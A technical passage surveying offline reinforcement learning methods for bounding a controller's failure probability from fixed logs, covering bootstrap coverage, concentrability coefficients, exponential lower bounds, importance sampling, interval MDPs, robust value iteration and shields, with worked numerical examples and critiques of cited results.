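In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well intervals based on the same large-sample theory perform with limited data. Their method learns a model from the logs, uses it to simulate many new sets of logs under the logging policy, and recomputes the plug-in estimate from each set. The spread of these estimates gives the confidence interval. They prove that the intervals' coverage approaches the stated confidence level as the number of episodes grows, if the logging policy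 has a positive probability of visiting every pair that the target policy uses.

One of their test systems is a grid in which an agent walks beside a cliff and sometimes moves in a random direction. The agent loses 50 points if it falls, which ends the run, and 1 point for every other move. The target policy is close to optimal, while the logging policy usually takes the action estimated to be best but sometimes explores. The table gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value over 100 repetitions.

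| Logged episodes | Coverage without a change of policy | Coverage with a change of policy | Average width with a change of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94% | 72% | 687 |
| 100 | 95% | 86% | 96 |
| 200 | 95% | 88% | 5.6 |
| 500 | 95% | 95% | 3.5 |

With 50 episodes, the intervals were accurate when the policy stayed the same, so the small sample alone doesn't explain the failure. After the policy changed, more than a quarter of the intervals missed the true value, even though they were very wide on average. This could happen if many intervals were far too narrow and a few were extremely wide. Resampling whole logged episodes instead gave 93% coverage and an average width of 944 with 50 episodes.

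The poor coverage probably arises because the simulated logs can't contain a transition that the real logs lack. In the five-state example, about 13% of sets of 100 runs through y contain no failure. The learned failure probability is then zero, so every simulated set of logs also lacks failures and the interval contains only zero. An interval built this way can therefore contain the true value for at most about 87% of sets, whatever its nominal confidence.

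The variance formula also leaves out the selection effect, because it assumes that π was fixed before anyone saw the logs. Yin and Wang give a bound that holds simultaneously for all deterministic H-step policies, including those whose action in a given state changes from step to step. It is of order √(H³S²A/K), compared with √(H²SA/K) for a single policy.

The extra factor of √(HS) comes from a union bound over all A^(HS) such policies, because a confidence limit depends on the logarithm of their number, HS · ln A. For 20 states and 100 steps, covering all of them makes the error bound about 45 times as large. As a share of the largest possible total reward, the bound again grows with √H, the same rate as the sum of expected visits times interval radius with a fixed number of episodes. The bound for a controller chosen from the logs can therefore grow with H even though the variance for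 one policy does not.

### Coverage coefficients in offline reinforcement learning

Research on offline reinforcement learning, which computes policies from fixed logs, usually summarizes coverage in a single number. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes two such numbers. Some papers use the smallest probability with which the logging policy visits any state-action pair. Others use the smallest ratio of the logging policy's visit probability to the optimal policy's. The amount of data needed grows polynomially with the reciprocal of either number.

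The first convention can be far too pessimistic. Xiao and colleagues point out that if no policy can reach some state, its visit probability is zero and, according to the theory, no amount of data is enough. But a state that no controller can reach doesn't affect any controller's performance. The same problem arises, less severely, with actions that the new controller avoids. If β had also tried a third action in one of every 10,000 episodes, the reciprocal of the smallest visit probability would rise from 100 to 10,000 at the start state, although π never takes that action.

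The second convention ignores pairs the optimal policy doesn't use. The reciprocal of the value it gives is the largest coverage ratio with the optimal policy in place of π, a number called a concentrability coefficient. Steier defines this coefficient as a measure of how well the logged data cover the states a target policy visits, and notes that if it is infinite, consistent improvement of the policy is impossible without further assumptions.

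The optimal policy is a natural reference for researchers who want to know whether logs are good enough to find a good policy. The engineer already has a policy, π, and wants to bound its failure probability, so the relevant ratios are those of π. These can be much larger than the optimal policy's, because an optimizer may send π into poorly covered states that look good only because of lucky outcomes in the logs. A bound can still be useful when the coefficient is infinite. At the state z above, which π enters in one run out of 1,000, the ratio was infinite, but the state added at most 0.1 percentage points of error to the failure probability.

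### A bound based on the distance between policies

Instead of comparing visits, one can compare the choices that π and β make in each state. Luo and colleagues present a version of the simulation lemma with two terms. Let ε_m be a limit on the model's error, averaged over the state-action pairs in the logs, and let ε_π be a limit on the difference between the action probabilities of the two policies in any state. Both are Kullback-Leibler divergences, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For rewards of up to R per step and a discount factor γ, the error in the value of π is at most

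√2 · Rγ/(1−γ)² · √ε_m + 2√2 · R/(1−γ)² · √ε_π

The proof goes from π in the learned model to π in the real system in three steps. It replaces π with β in the model, then replaces the model with the real system while keeping β, and then replaces β with π. The second step depends only on the model's average error under β. The first and third depend on how far apart the two policies are, and together they account for the factor of 2 in the second term.

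This version suits models such as neural networks, for which an engineer can measure the average error on logged data but can't count visits to each state. With tables of counts, it usually gives a much weaker result than expected visits times interval radius. For eventual failure, the same argument with total variation distance gives

Σ_{s,a} N^β(s,a) · e(s,a) + 2d

where d limits how much replacing β with π can change the failure probability, in the model and in the real system alike. In the example, the two policies differ only in the start state, where β takes b with probability 0.01 and π always does. Their total variation distance there is 0.99, so the second term is 1.98. The bound exceeds 1 and excludes nothing, whereas the visit-based bound was 0.52.

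The second term loosens the policy-distance bound even when the policies are close. If a controller takes b in 5% of runs instead of 1%, the distance is 0.04 and the bound is 0.057 + 0.08, or about 0.14. The visit-based bound for the same controller is 0.076. More logs would reduce the visit-based bound towards zero, but the policy-distance bound would never fall below 0.08, because the second term doesn't depend on the amount of data.

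With discounting, the coefficients make the bound uninformative at even smaller differences between the policies. For R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the second term alone exceeds 100, the largest possible total reward, once ε_π is above 0.0000125. If β chooses between two actions with equal probability, π can reach this value of ε_π by taking one of them with probability 0.5025.

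## How much logged data poor coverage can require

The coverage ratio at y is 100 because π differs from what β usually does in a single decision. If π takes several rarely logged actions in a row, their ratios multiply, and the data needed for a useful bound grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

### A chain in front of y

Suppose a run must pass through a chain of ten states before it enters y. In each state, one of the four available actions advances the run and the other three end it safely. The new controller π always advances, so it enters y in every run and fails with probability 2%, as before. A logging policy that chooses actions uniformly at random advances through h states with probability 4^−h, so it enters y about once in a million runs.

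In the original example, 10,000 episodes contained 100 runs through y, which gave an exact upper limit of 7.0% on the failure probability. With the chain in front, collecting 100 such runs takes about 105 million episodes. In a log of 10,000 episodes, the deepest run typically reaches depth six or seven, and 99% of such logs contain no visit to y.

If wrong actions send the run back to the start instead of ending it, one visit to y still takes 1.4 million transitions on average. It takes just as many when wrong actions end the run, because an average episode then makes only 1.33 transitions in the chain.

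A logging policy that resembles π gives far better coverage. If β advanced with probability 0.9 in each state, it would enter y in 35% of its runs, and the coverage ratio would be 2.9, compared with 1,024 if it advanced with probability 0.5.

Missing data can also make y look safe. Xiao and colleagues analyse a plug-in method that sets every transition probability of an unvisited state-action pair to zero. An unvisited state then never leads to failure, so an optimizer that minimizes the estimated failure probability may choose a controller because the logs contain no data about it.

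### The cost of finding a good controller

Xiao and colleagues prove that nobody can avoid the exponential cost by choosing a better logging policy, if they must fix that policy before they know the system. With S states, A actions and H steps, finding a policy within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ takes, in the worst case, at least on the order of

A^min(S−1, H) · ln(1/δ) / ε²

episodes. The proof uses a chain of H states. In each state, the advancing action is the one that the logging policy takes least often, so its probability is at most 1/A. A run that completes the chain receives a noisy reward, whose mean is 2ε in one version of the system and −2ε in the other. All other rewards are zero. A good policy has to complete the chain more than half the time in one version and less than half the time in the other, so no policy is good in both.

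The logs can distinguish the two versions only through rewards from completed chains. If the noise has variance 1, each completion adds 8ε² to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of logs, and m episodes contain at most m/A^H completions on average. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, any method then fails in at least one version with probability at least

¼ · exp(−8mε² / A^H)

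For four actions, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 21 million episodes are needed. Uniform logging is best in the worst case, because any other policy gives some action a probability below 1/A, and the worst-case system can require that action. For the long-run average reward, Xiao and colleagues prove that no finite amount of data is enough for all systems. The end of the chain may lead to the reward with only a tiny probability and otherwise back to the start. A controller that keeps repeating the chain eventually reaches the reward, but the transition to it may never appear in the logs.

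### How far the upper bounds match

For the plug-in method with uniform logging, Xiao and colleagues state an upper bound on the amount of logged data needed. It is proportional to A^(min(H,S)+2) times a polynomial in the number of states and the horizon. They state a similar bound for pessimistic methods, which deliberately underestimate the value of poorly covered choices. Both bounds use an upper limit on the coverage ratio at step t. Uniform logging takes each of the first t + 1 actions of π with probability 1/A, so the ratio is at most A^(t+1). They also claim that the ratio never exceeds A^S, however long the run.

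That claim is false when runs can revisit a state. Suppose one of two actions stays in a state and the other ends the run. A controller that always stays does so ten times in every run, but uniform logging does so in only one run out of 1,024, even though A^S is only 4. The proof treats choosing a new random action at every step as equivalent to drawing one deterministic policy at random and keeping it. The two differ because a deterministic policy repeats its action when it returns to a state.

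Pooling the steps solves the problem in this small system, since earlier visits provide data on the same action. It doesn't help in a chain of ten states with two actions each, where the right action advances with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays, and the wrong one ends the episode. Under uniform logging, an episode gets past each state with probability 1/11, so one completion takes 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, episodes on average. A controller that always takes the right action completes the chain within 200 steps in more than 99% of episodes. As such chains get longer, the required data eventually exceeds the stated upper bound, so that bound can't hold in general when S is smaller than H.

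The bound with exponent H is unaffected. If transitions are deterministic, an exponent of S is also correct up to polynomial factors, because any state a controller can reach is at most S − 1 actions away, and uniform logging takes those actions with probability at least 1/A^(S−1).

### Good logging policies and direct sampling

The number of episodes needed can be exponential even when the logging policy β already performs well, because a good return doesn't imply that β takes the actions π needs. In the version of the chain with a positive reward, the best possible return is 2ε, so a policy that almost never completes the chain is already within 2ε of the best. Halving that gap still takes exponentially many episodes.

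Xiao and colleagues point out that promising results on offline benchmarks almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They consider this collection method unrealistic and argue that it favours algorithms that exploit it. Such data resemble the case above in which β advances with probability 0.9.

The need for exponentially many runs disappears if a simulator can start in any chosen state, because the engineer can then sample 100 runs directly from y without passing through the chain. For discounted rewards, the number of samples needed is on the order of SA/(ε²(1−γ)³), which is polynomial, and the plug-in method essentially achieves it. Adaptive exploration would also avoid the exponential requirement, but an engineer with fixed logs can't collect new data.

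### From finding a controller to certifying one

Xiao and colleagues prove their lower bound for the problem of finding a policy, but its central argument also applies to certifying π. If two systems differ only in whether y always or never leads to failure, logs without a visit to y are equally likely in both. When y always leads to failure, a valid 95% upper bound must equal 1 in at least 95% of logs. Only 1% of logs with 10,000 episodes contain a visit, so even when y never leads to failure, any method's bound can be below 1 in at most 5% + 1% = 6% of logs.

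Xiao and colleagues took their construction from a 2015 remark by Li, Munos and Szepesvári, who observed without formal proof that evaluating a given policy requires exponentially many episodes in the worst case.

However, how hard a controller is to certify depends on which states it visits. In the chain in front of y, a controller that ends every run at the first state never fails, and the logs contain thousands of examples of its action. The safest controller is therefore easy to find in this system, even though π is hard to certify. In the system with the hidden reward, the return of a controller that avoids the chain is easy to estimate, but nobody can tell whether that controller is the best.

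The result that uniform logging is best also does not apply to a controller known in advance, since logs from that controller itself have a coverage ratio of 1. The factor 1/ε² can also fall to 1/ε if the logs contain no failures, as with direct testing. The number of runs needed through y then rises from about 300 for a limit of 1% to about 3,000 for 0.1%, but each of these runs still takes a million episodes.

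### Reweighting whole runs

Importance sampling weights each logged run by the product of its action-probability ratios. It gives an unbiased estimate without a transition model, and the process doesn't have to be Markov, provided the engineer knows the action probabilities of β. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) point out in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a plug-in estimate is generally biased because it depends nonlinearly on the transition probabilities, and that this bias is largest when π takes some actions much more often than β.

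In the chain, reweighting is no better than the learned model, because only runs that enter y have a weight above zero.

Reweighting can also fail when coverage is good. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* gives an example with states arranged in a circle, which we adapt here to a failure probability. A robot starts at one of ten positions on a circle, chosen uniformly at random, makes 100 moves and then tries to dock. Docking fails with a probability that depends on the position and averages 10% over the ten positions. The logging policy moves clockwise with probability 0.8, and π moves counterclockwise with probability 0.8. By symmetry, the robot is equally likely to end at each position under either policy, so π fails in 10% of runs.

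The engineer uses 10,000 episodes to learn where each move leads. These episodes include about 1,000 docking attempts at each position. The plug-in estimate has a standard deviation of at most 0.3 percentage points.

In importance sampling, each clockwise move multiplies the weight by 1/4 and each counterclockwise move multiplies it by 4. A typical episode has 80 clockwise moves and 20 counterclockwise ones, so its weight is 4⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻³⁶. The average weight is still 1, because a few very rare episodes have enormous weights. Only about one log in five million contains any episode with a weight of 1 or more, so in practice the estimated failure probability is zero. The mean squared weight is 3.25¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁵¹, and it grows by a factor of 3.25 with every move.

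Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but the few episodes with the largest weights determine almost all of it. Weighting each outcome only by the decisions before it doesn't help either, because every decision comes before docking.

Even with a single decision, reweighting can be less precise than the plug-in estimate. In the five-state example, each episode with b has a weight of 100. If β took b 110 times instead of 100, the reweighted estimate of the probability that π reaches the goal would be about 108%. The standard deviation of the reweighted estimate is 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the plug-in estimate, which divides by the actual number of episodes with b. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) proves a general version of this for one-step problems. The error of importance weighting is sensitive to the size of the weights.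 The error from averaging the observed rewards for each action is less sensitive to them, and its worst case is within a constant factor of the best possible for a given number of actions.

### Weighting by state visits

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* replaces the product over a whole run with a weight w(s) for each state, the share of time that π spends there divided by the share that β spends there. The logs have to reveal these weights, since π has never run. The method uses a balance condition: w(s') must equal the average of

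w(s) · π(a|s) / β(a|s)

over the logged transitions that lead into s'. The paper finds w by training it against a second function, chosen to make any violation of the condition as large as possible.

In the docking example, every position has weight 1, so the estimate is the observed failure frequency, which is as precise as the plug-in estimate. If states are counted in a table and the logged action frequencies replace β(a|s), the balance condition is the equation for visits in the learned model, so the two methods agree for long runs. Weighting by visits is more useful where states are continuous or too numerous to count. It requires β to visit every state, and in the chain it still needs a weight of about a million for y.

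Liu and colleagues construct a two-step example in which this method has a variance of 0.32 even with exact weights, compared with 0.23 for weighting whole runs. The whole-run method gives both steps the same weight, so their errors can partly offset each other. This can't happen when estimating a failure probability, because a run fails at most once, so there is no second outcome to offset the first. Replacing the product with its average over all histories that lead to the same state and action at the same step can therefore only reduce the variance.

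### Estimating every transition from one log

Other results concern how long a log must be to estimate the whole transition model, so that it can serve any controller the engineer later chooses. Banerjee, Honnappa and Rao (2024), in *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains*, study a single long run with d states and k actions. The logging policy may depend on the whole history, as a human operator's choices often do. If the influence of the past fades exponentially fast, observed frequencies estimate every row to a fixed accuracy after about d²k steps, and no other estimator does substantially better in the worst case. This is expected, because the model has dk rows of d entries each. If the influence fades more slowly, their guarantee needs about d²k² steps, so they warn against assuming without evidence that a logging policy has no memory.

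These figures apply only if the logs return to every state-action pair often enough. The theorems use an upper bound T on the expected time until any given pair occurs again, whatever has happened so far. In the best case, T is on the order of dk. For the chain whose wrong actions lead back to the start, dk is 44, but T is at least 1.4 million because it takes that long on average to enter y. The guarantee for slow fading requires on the order of T² steps, or about two trillion, so the amount of data needed for this chain still grows exponentially even though the formula is polynomial in T.

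Later work extends these results but keeps the dependence on coverage. *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains* (2025) shows when the errors in observed frequencies approach a normal distribution under history-dependent logging, and derives large-sample guarantees for evaluating a new policy. A central condition is that the logged data sufficiently cover all state-action pairs. For continuous states, the sample size in *Adaptive Estimation of the Transition Density of Controlled Markov Chains* (2025) still depends on return times, but to small regions instead of single states. *Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity* (2026) derives a lower bound on the excess cost of a learned policy, using a lower bound on the error of estimated transition matrices.

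Li and colleagues instead ask how pessimistic an estimate for a new policy has to be, given one long log. Their estimate is the lowest average reward over all transition models that are statistically close enough to the data. It is the least pessimistic estimate whose chance of being too optimistic falls at a chosen exponential rate as the log grows. Their measure of closeness weights the error in each row by how often the logging policy uses that row, so it permits large errors where the logs contain few visits. Because a single limit covers all the rows together, finding the worst model is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is known.

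## Worst-case reachability in an interval model, and choosing a controller by it

The worst model is hard to find when a single limit covers the errors in all rows, but giving each row its own limits makes it easy. If every transition probability has an interval, a small change to the recursion for the failure probability gives the highest failure probability of any model within the intervals. The same method can also be used to choose a controller, although in the five-state example this gives the less safe one.

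### The worst distribution in each state

An interval MDP has the same states and actions as an ordinary MDP but gives only an interval for each transition probability. Let C(s,a) be the set of distributions over next states that respect all the intervals for action a in state s. The worst-case failure probability of π within k steps, v̄_k, is 1 inside U. Outside U, v̄_0 is 0, and for k ≥ 1

v̄_k(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · max_{q in C(s,a)} Σ_s' q(s') · v̄_{k−1}(s')

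Researchers call this recursion robust value iteration. The maximization only requires sorting the next states by v̄_{k−1}, from most to least dangerous. Each state first gets the lowest probability its interval permits. The remaining probability then goes to the states in sorted order, and each state reaches the upper end of its interval before the next one receives any more. No other permitted distribution gives a higher sum, because any change would move probability from a more dangerous state to a less dangerous one.

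At y, the Hoeffding half-width is 0.0523. The lower ends of the intervals are 0 for the unsafe state, 0.8477 for staying and 0.0457 for the goal, which leaves 0.1066 of probability to assign. The worst case assigns 0.0543 of this to the unsafe state, raising it to its upper end, and the remaining 0.0523 to staying, raising it to 0.9. The goal stays at 0.0457.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, instead limit each row's L1 distance from the observed frequencies. Their inner step starts from those frequencies and shifts probability from the least dangerous successors to the most dangerous, up to a total of half the L1 limit. At y this produces the same distribution, since half the L1 limit is also 0.0523.

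### Why the result is an upper bound

Suppose the true probabilities lie within the intervals and v_{k−1} ≤ v̄_{k−1} in every state. Then for any state outside U

v_k(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) · v_{k−1}(s') ≤ Σ_a π(a|s) · Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) · v̄_{k−1}(s') ≤ v̄_k(s)

The second inequality holds because P(·|s,a) is one of the distributions in C(s,a). Since v_0 = v̄_0, the bound holds for every k by induction. It also holds when the controller is chosen from the same logs.

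Without a deadline, the values v̄_k rise towards the worst-case probability of ever failing, so stopping the iteration early gives a figure that is too low. At y, ten rounds give 35%, but the limit is 54%. The same induction shows that no v̄_k can exceed a candidate bound w if w is nowhere negative, is at least 1 in U, and in every other state is at least as large as its own worst-case average over the next states.

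### Certified figures for the example

Under the worst distribution at y, the system moves to the unsafe state with probability 0.0543 and stays at y with probability 0.9. The worst-case probability of eventual failure is therefore 0.0543/0.1, or 54%. The same calculation at x gives 10%. The table compares these figures with those from tighter intervals.

| Intervals | Bound for b (true value 2%) | Bound for a (true value 5%) |
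|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 54% | 10% |
| Confidence sequence | 21% | 6.4% |
| Exact binomial, counts treated as fixed | 11% | 5.7% |
| Exact binomial, departures only | 7.9% | 5.5% |

With exact intervals, the probability of moving from y to the unsafe state is at most 0.0095 and the probability of moving to the goal is at least 0.0747. Dividing 0.0095 by their sum gives 11%. Strictly, this isn't a valid 95% bound, because the count at y is random. The confidence sequence allows for this and gives 21%. Counting only departures from y avoids the problem and gives 7.9%.

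### Comparison with the simulation lemma

The simulation lemma gave the same 54%, and both methods give 33% for failure within ten steps. They agree because, at each visit to y, the worst case moves the full 0.0523 of probability from the goal, where the failure probability is 0, to the unsafe state, where it is 1. This is the largest possible gap, and the lemma assumes it everywhere.

If the next states have similar failure probabilities, the interval calculation gives a tighter bound than the simulation lemma. Suppose b led to one of two waiting rooms, each of which always leads to y, and the logs contained 100 uses of b. The engineer would know the probability of entering each room only to within about 0.17, and the simulation lemma would add this error to the bound, raising it to 71%. The interval calculation would add nothing, because both rooms have the same worst-case value.

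The calculation can never give a higher bound than the lemma, provided both use the same set of models. The worst model belongs to that set, so the lemma limits how far its failure probability can be from the plug-in estimate. For rows with many successors, an L1 limit in the recursion may give a tighter result than separate intervals.

The recursion also handles combinations of intervals that are hard to work through by hand. The earlier bound of 15% for ten steps, which combined a confidence sequence with Hoeffding intervals, assumed that every run spends all nine remaining steps in y. Robust value iteration with the same intervals gives 12%, because it accounts for runs that stop visiting y once they fail or reach the goal.

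### Errors that are unlikely to occur together

The worst model sets every transition probability to the most harmful end of its interval, which is extremely unlikely when the errors in different rows are independent.

Suppose a run passes through 25 states in turn, each of which leads to failure with some small probability and otherwise to the next state. For each state, the logs contain 100 failures in 100,000 visits, with the number of visits fixed in advance. The plug-in estimate of the failure probability is 2.47%. If the engineer divides a permitted error of 0.05 equally among the 25 states, the exact upper limit in each is 0.00135, and the worst-case failure probability is 3.32%. That is 0.85 percentage points above the estimate, while two standard deviations of the estimate are 0.1 points. The margin grows in proportion to the number of states, but the standard deviation grows with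 the square root of that number.

Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, explain that the calculation is tractable only because the distributions for different state-action pairs can vary independently, a property called rectangularity. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, warn that this independence can also make rectangular sets overly conservative. With a deadline, the recursion may even assign different distributions to the same state-action pair at different steps, although each pair has only one in the true system.

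Knowledge of how the rows are related can remove some of this looseness. If the engineer knew that all 25 states had the same failure probability, the logs would contain 2,500 failures in 2.5 million visits, and the certified figure would fall from 3.32% to 2.57%. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* extends this idea to probabilities that are related without being equal. In its example, a Mars rover receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command arrives is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels and the weights depend on the rover's position. Every interval [l, u] from the logs then becomes a constraint

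l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u

Together the constraints define a region of possible reliabilities, which can narrow the interval for a position the rover has never visited. The resulting sets are no longer rectangular, and computing the best worst-case controller for them is NP-hard in general. The paper therefore encloses them in larger sets for which the problem is easier to solve. This preserves the guarantee but loses some of the gain from the constraints.

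### Choosing the controller with the lowest bound

To choose a controller, the engineer replaces the average over π's actions in the recursion with a minimum:

v̄_k(s) = min_a max_{q in C(s,a)} Σ_s' q(s') · v̄_{k−1}(s')

The minimizing actions form the controller with the lowest worst-case failure probability. In the learned model, the best action at the start is b, with an estimated failure probability of 2%, compared with 5% for a. However, a has the lowest worst-case failure probability under every set of intervals in the table above. The true failure probabilities equal the estimates in this example, so the cautious choice, a, fails two and a half times as often as b.

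How long this mistake persists depends heavily on how the intervals are computed. If the logs grow while the observed proportions stay the same, Hoeffding intervals put b's bound below a's only after about 2.5 million episodes. With exact intervals on departures, 25,000 episodes are enough, and the bounds are then 5.0% for b and 5.3% for a. Much of the conservatism in this example comes from Hoeffding's inequality rather than from planning for the worst case.

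Caution is reasonable here because if b failed in 6% of runs, about 6% of logs with 100 runs through y would still contain two failures or fewer, and an engineer who trusts the lowest estimate would then choose b. Lin and colleagues argue that optimizing for a single learned model is fragile when the new policy visits poorly covered state-action pairs, while worst-case planning avoids actions whose consequences are sensitive to errors in the model. If the intervals contain the true transition probabilities, the controller with the lowest certified bound also fails no more often than the certified bound for any other controller. So if the logs cover some good controller well, the chosen controller can't be much worse than that one.

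The case against caution is that a wide interval doesn't imply a high risk. Suppose that, before any runs, the engineer treated every failure probability for b from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After two failures in 100 runs, b's expected failure probability would be 2.9%, and there would be an 11% chance that its true failure probability exceeded a's 5%. Someone who wants the fewest expected failures would choose b.

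*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2026) makes a more general version of this objection, using an example in which an agent chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The logs cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always plays the first machine, even when the second is far better. A Bayesian agent averages over the possible payout rates, tries the second machine and then settles on the better one. It earns a little less than the penalized agent when the second machine is worse, and much more when it is better.

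Their full algorithm performed about as well as leading conservative methods across 33 benchmark datasets and set the best known result on seven. But these results are for average returns, and the Bayesian agent's advantage comes partly from experimenting after deployment. Here, trying b can cause an irreversible failure, rather than just the loss of one round as with a slot machine.

An engineer with a fixed safety requirement can use the bounds to check which actions meet it and the estimates to choose among those actions. If the failure probability must be at most 10%, both actions meet the requirement according to the bounds based on departures. The engineer can then choose b for its lower estimate without losing the guarantee.

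### A shield computed from fixed logs

Galesloot and colleagues separate safety from performance in a similar way. Their method takes as given which states are goals, which are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and derives the intervals from the logs. For each action in each state, it computes the worst-case probability of reaching a goal without failing if the controller takes that action and then the best available actions. A shield permits the action only if this probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is a chosen risk threshold. In the five-state example with Hoeffding intervals and θ = 0.2, the shield would permit a and forbid b.

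They added the shield to two existing methods for improving on a logging policy. The main one keeps the logging policy's action probabilities wherever the logs contain too few examples, and otherwise picks the actions with the highest estimated reward. They tested on four benchmarks, allowing a 10% chance that at least one interval excludes the true probability.

| Benchmark | Task | States | θ |
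|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | Reach a goal and avoid five traps | 50 | 0.2 |
| Wet Chicken | Paddle close to a waterfall without going over it | 26 | 0.2 |
| Frozen Lake | Cross a slippery grid with holes in it | 64 | 0.2 |
| Pacman | Cross a maze with two randomly moving ghosts | 117,649 | 0.01 |

Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times, collecting new logs each time, and reported the average return over all runs and over the ten worst. Shielded methods generally did better than unshielded ones on both measures with small datasets, and the two performed similarly with large ones. The difference was greatest in Pacman, where the average return of the ten worst shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size.

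In Frozen Lake, the shielded methods were so cautious when trained on little data that they avoided the holes but did not reach the goal, and their returns were barely above zero. On some benchmarks, the shielded version of the logging policy performed worse with larger datasets, as the intervals shrank and more actions passed the fixed threshold.

These experiments are good evidence that a shield stops an optimizer from exploiting errors in a small dataset. They are weaker evidence about the bounds, because the reported results are returns. In these benchmarks a negative average return implies some chance of failure, but failure is still possible when the average is positive, and we can't tell from the average return how far the certified probability is from the true one.

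### From permitted actions to a bound for the controller

The main theorem of Galesloot and colleagues assumes the best continuation after a permitted action. A controller that uses only permitted actions may not follow that continuation, so its failure probability can be far above θ.

Consider a state in which the controller can either finish, which always reaches the goal, or wait, which leads to failure with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the same state. Waiting once and then finishing succeeds with probability 0.9, so a shield with θ = 0.2 permits waiting. The shield applies the same test after every wait, so it always permits another. A controller that waits ten times before finishing fails in 65% of runs, and one that never finishes is certain to fail. Galesloot and colleagues say they ignore past risk to keep the calculation tractable, and they define a safe policy as one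 that uses only permitted actions. Their guarantee is correct under that definition, but it doesn't bound the failure probability of the controller the engineer deploys.

The engineer can fix this by running robust value iteration again once the learning method has produced π, this time with π's own action probabilities in place of the best continuation. The same intervals remain valid, so the second calculation needs no new data and uses no more of the permitted error.

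Baheri and Wei's bound holds for every controller that a shield might face, because their recursion takes the maximum failure probability over all permitted actions. In the waiting example, the bound would be 65% for ten steps, so a shield with a 20% limit would have to forbid waiting. In the five-state example with Hoeffding intervals, the bound is 54% if the shield permits both actions and 10% if it forbids b. To find a shield that meets a given limit, they remove actions one at a time, starting with those whose removal reduces the risk most relative to how often the task needs them. They do not claim that the resulting shield is the least restrictive possible.

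The application is software agents that use language models to choose actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. Developers replace these models often, and a bound that covers any controller saves them from repeating the calculation. The state is a short list of facts about the environment, which may leave out relevant history. If that history can change a row of transition probabilities by at most η in L1 distance, the bound for T steps rises by at most Tη/2.

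### When the intervals exclude the true probabilities

The proof of the upper bound requires the true probabilities to lie within the intervals, and two common choices in implementations can prevent this.

One option is to raise the lower end of every interval to a small positive number, so that no possible transition disappears from the model. Galesloot and colleagues use 10⁻⁸, while Suilen and colleagues use 10⁻⁴ and explicitly don't require it to be below the smallest true probability. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), which studies systems where several players act at once, uses 10⁻⁵ in one of its calculations.

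Suppose a run stayed in a state on all of a million logged visits, and the engineer knows that it could also move to the goal or the unsafe state. The Hoeffding upper end for the unsafe transition is about 0.0017. If the lower end for the goal transition is 10⁻⁴, the certified upper bound on the probability of eventual failure is 0.0017/0.0018, or about 94%. But if the true probabilities are 10⁻⁶ for the unsafe state and 10⁻⁸ for the goal, 99% of runs fail. The bound is wrong because the true probability of moving to the goal is below the lower end of its interval.

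For reachability, the engineer can leave the lower end at zero. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* notes that robust value iteration handles such intervals directly, and that positive lower ends matter for more general requirements that depend on which transitions exist. In this case the certified failure probability rises to 100%, which is a valid but uninformative bound.

The other choice is to centre the interval somewhere besides the observed frequency. Suilen and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues start from a Bayesian estimate that draws every row towards equal probabilities, then apply Hoeffding's half-width around it. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance between the true probability and the observed frequency, so its guarantee doesn't apply to the shifted interval. In some of their experiments, the shift has the same effect as adding nine observations of every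 possible successor.

With many successors and few visits, the shift can move the interval off the true value. Suppose an action has ten possible successors, and one with probability 0.99 occurs 99 times in 100 visits. The shifted estimate is (99 + 9)/(100 + 90), or 0.57. With the half-width of 0.17 for δ_T = 0.0083, the interval ends at 0.73, well below the true value of 0.99. The shift shrinks faster than the half-width as data accumulate, so it matters mainly for rarely visited pairs. Centring the interval on the observed frequency removes the problem.

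### How tight the bounds are in experiments

After each update of their interval model, Suilen and colleagues computed the policy with the best worst-case performance and subtracted its true performance from its certified performance. When the goal is to maximize a quantity, such as the probability of success, a negative difference means the certificate was conservative and a positive difference means it was misleading. They repeated this 100 times in each of six environments, including a simplified aircraft collision problem, a slippery grid with traps and a betting game.

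Policies computed from point estimates were often misleading in this sense, while the interval methods were usually conservative. A Bayesian method gave the smallest gaps. Its intervals can widen again when new data contradict them, but they have no guaranteed coverage. The paper's formula for the Hoeffding half-width contains an error, and if the implementation has the same error, those intervals were much too narrow.

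The choice of interval can matter a lot. In one comparison, on a chain of 30 states, the Bayesian and Hoeffding methods briefly chose wrong actions and recovered within about 100 runs. A third method, adapted from the reinforcement learning algorithm UCRL2, took more than 100,000. Suilen and colleagues attribute its slowness to broader exploration, but its intervals were also very wide. UCRL2's formula limits the L1 distance of a whole row, and they applied that limit to each transition separately. By our calculation, the resulting half-width is more than 30 times that of a Hoeffding interval with the permitted error properly divided. Reaching the same width would take about 1,000 times as many visits, which is roughly the ratio between the two recovery times.

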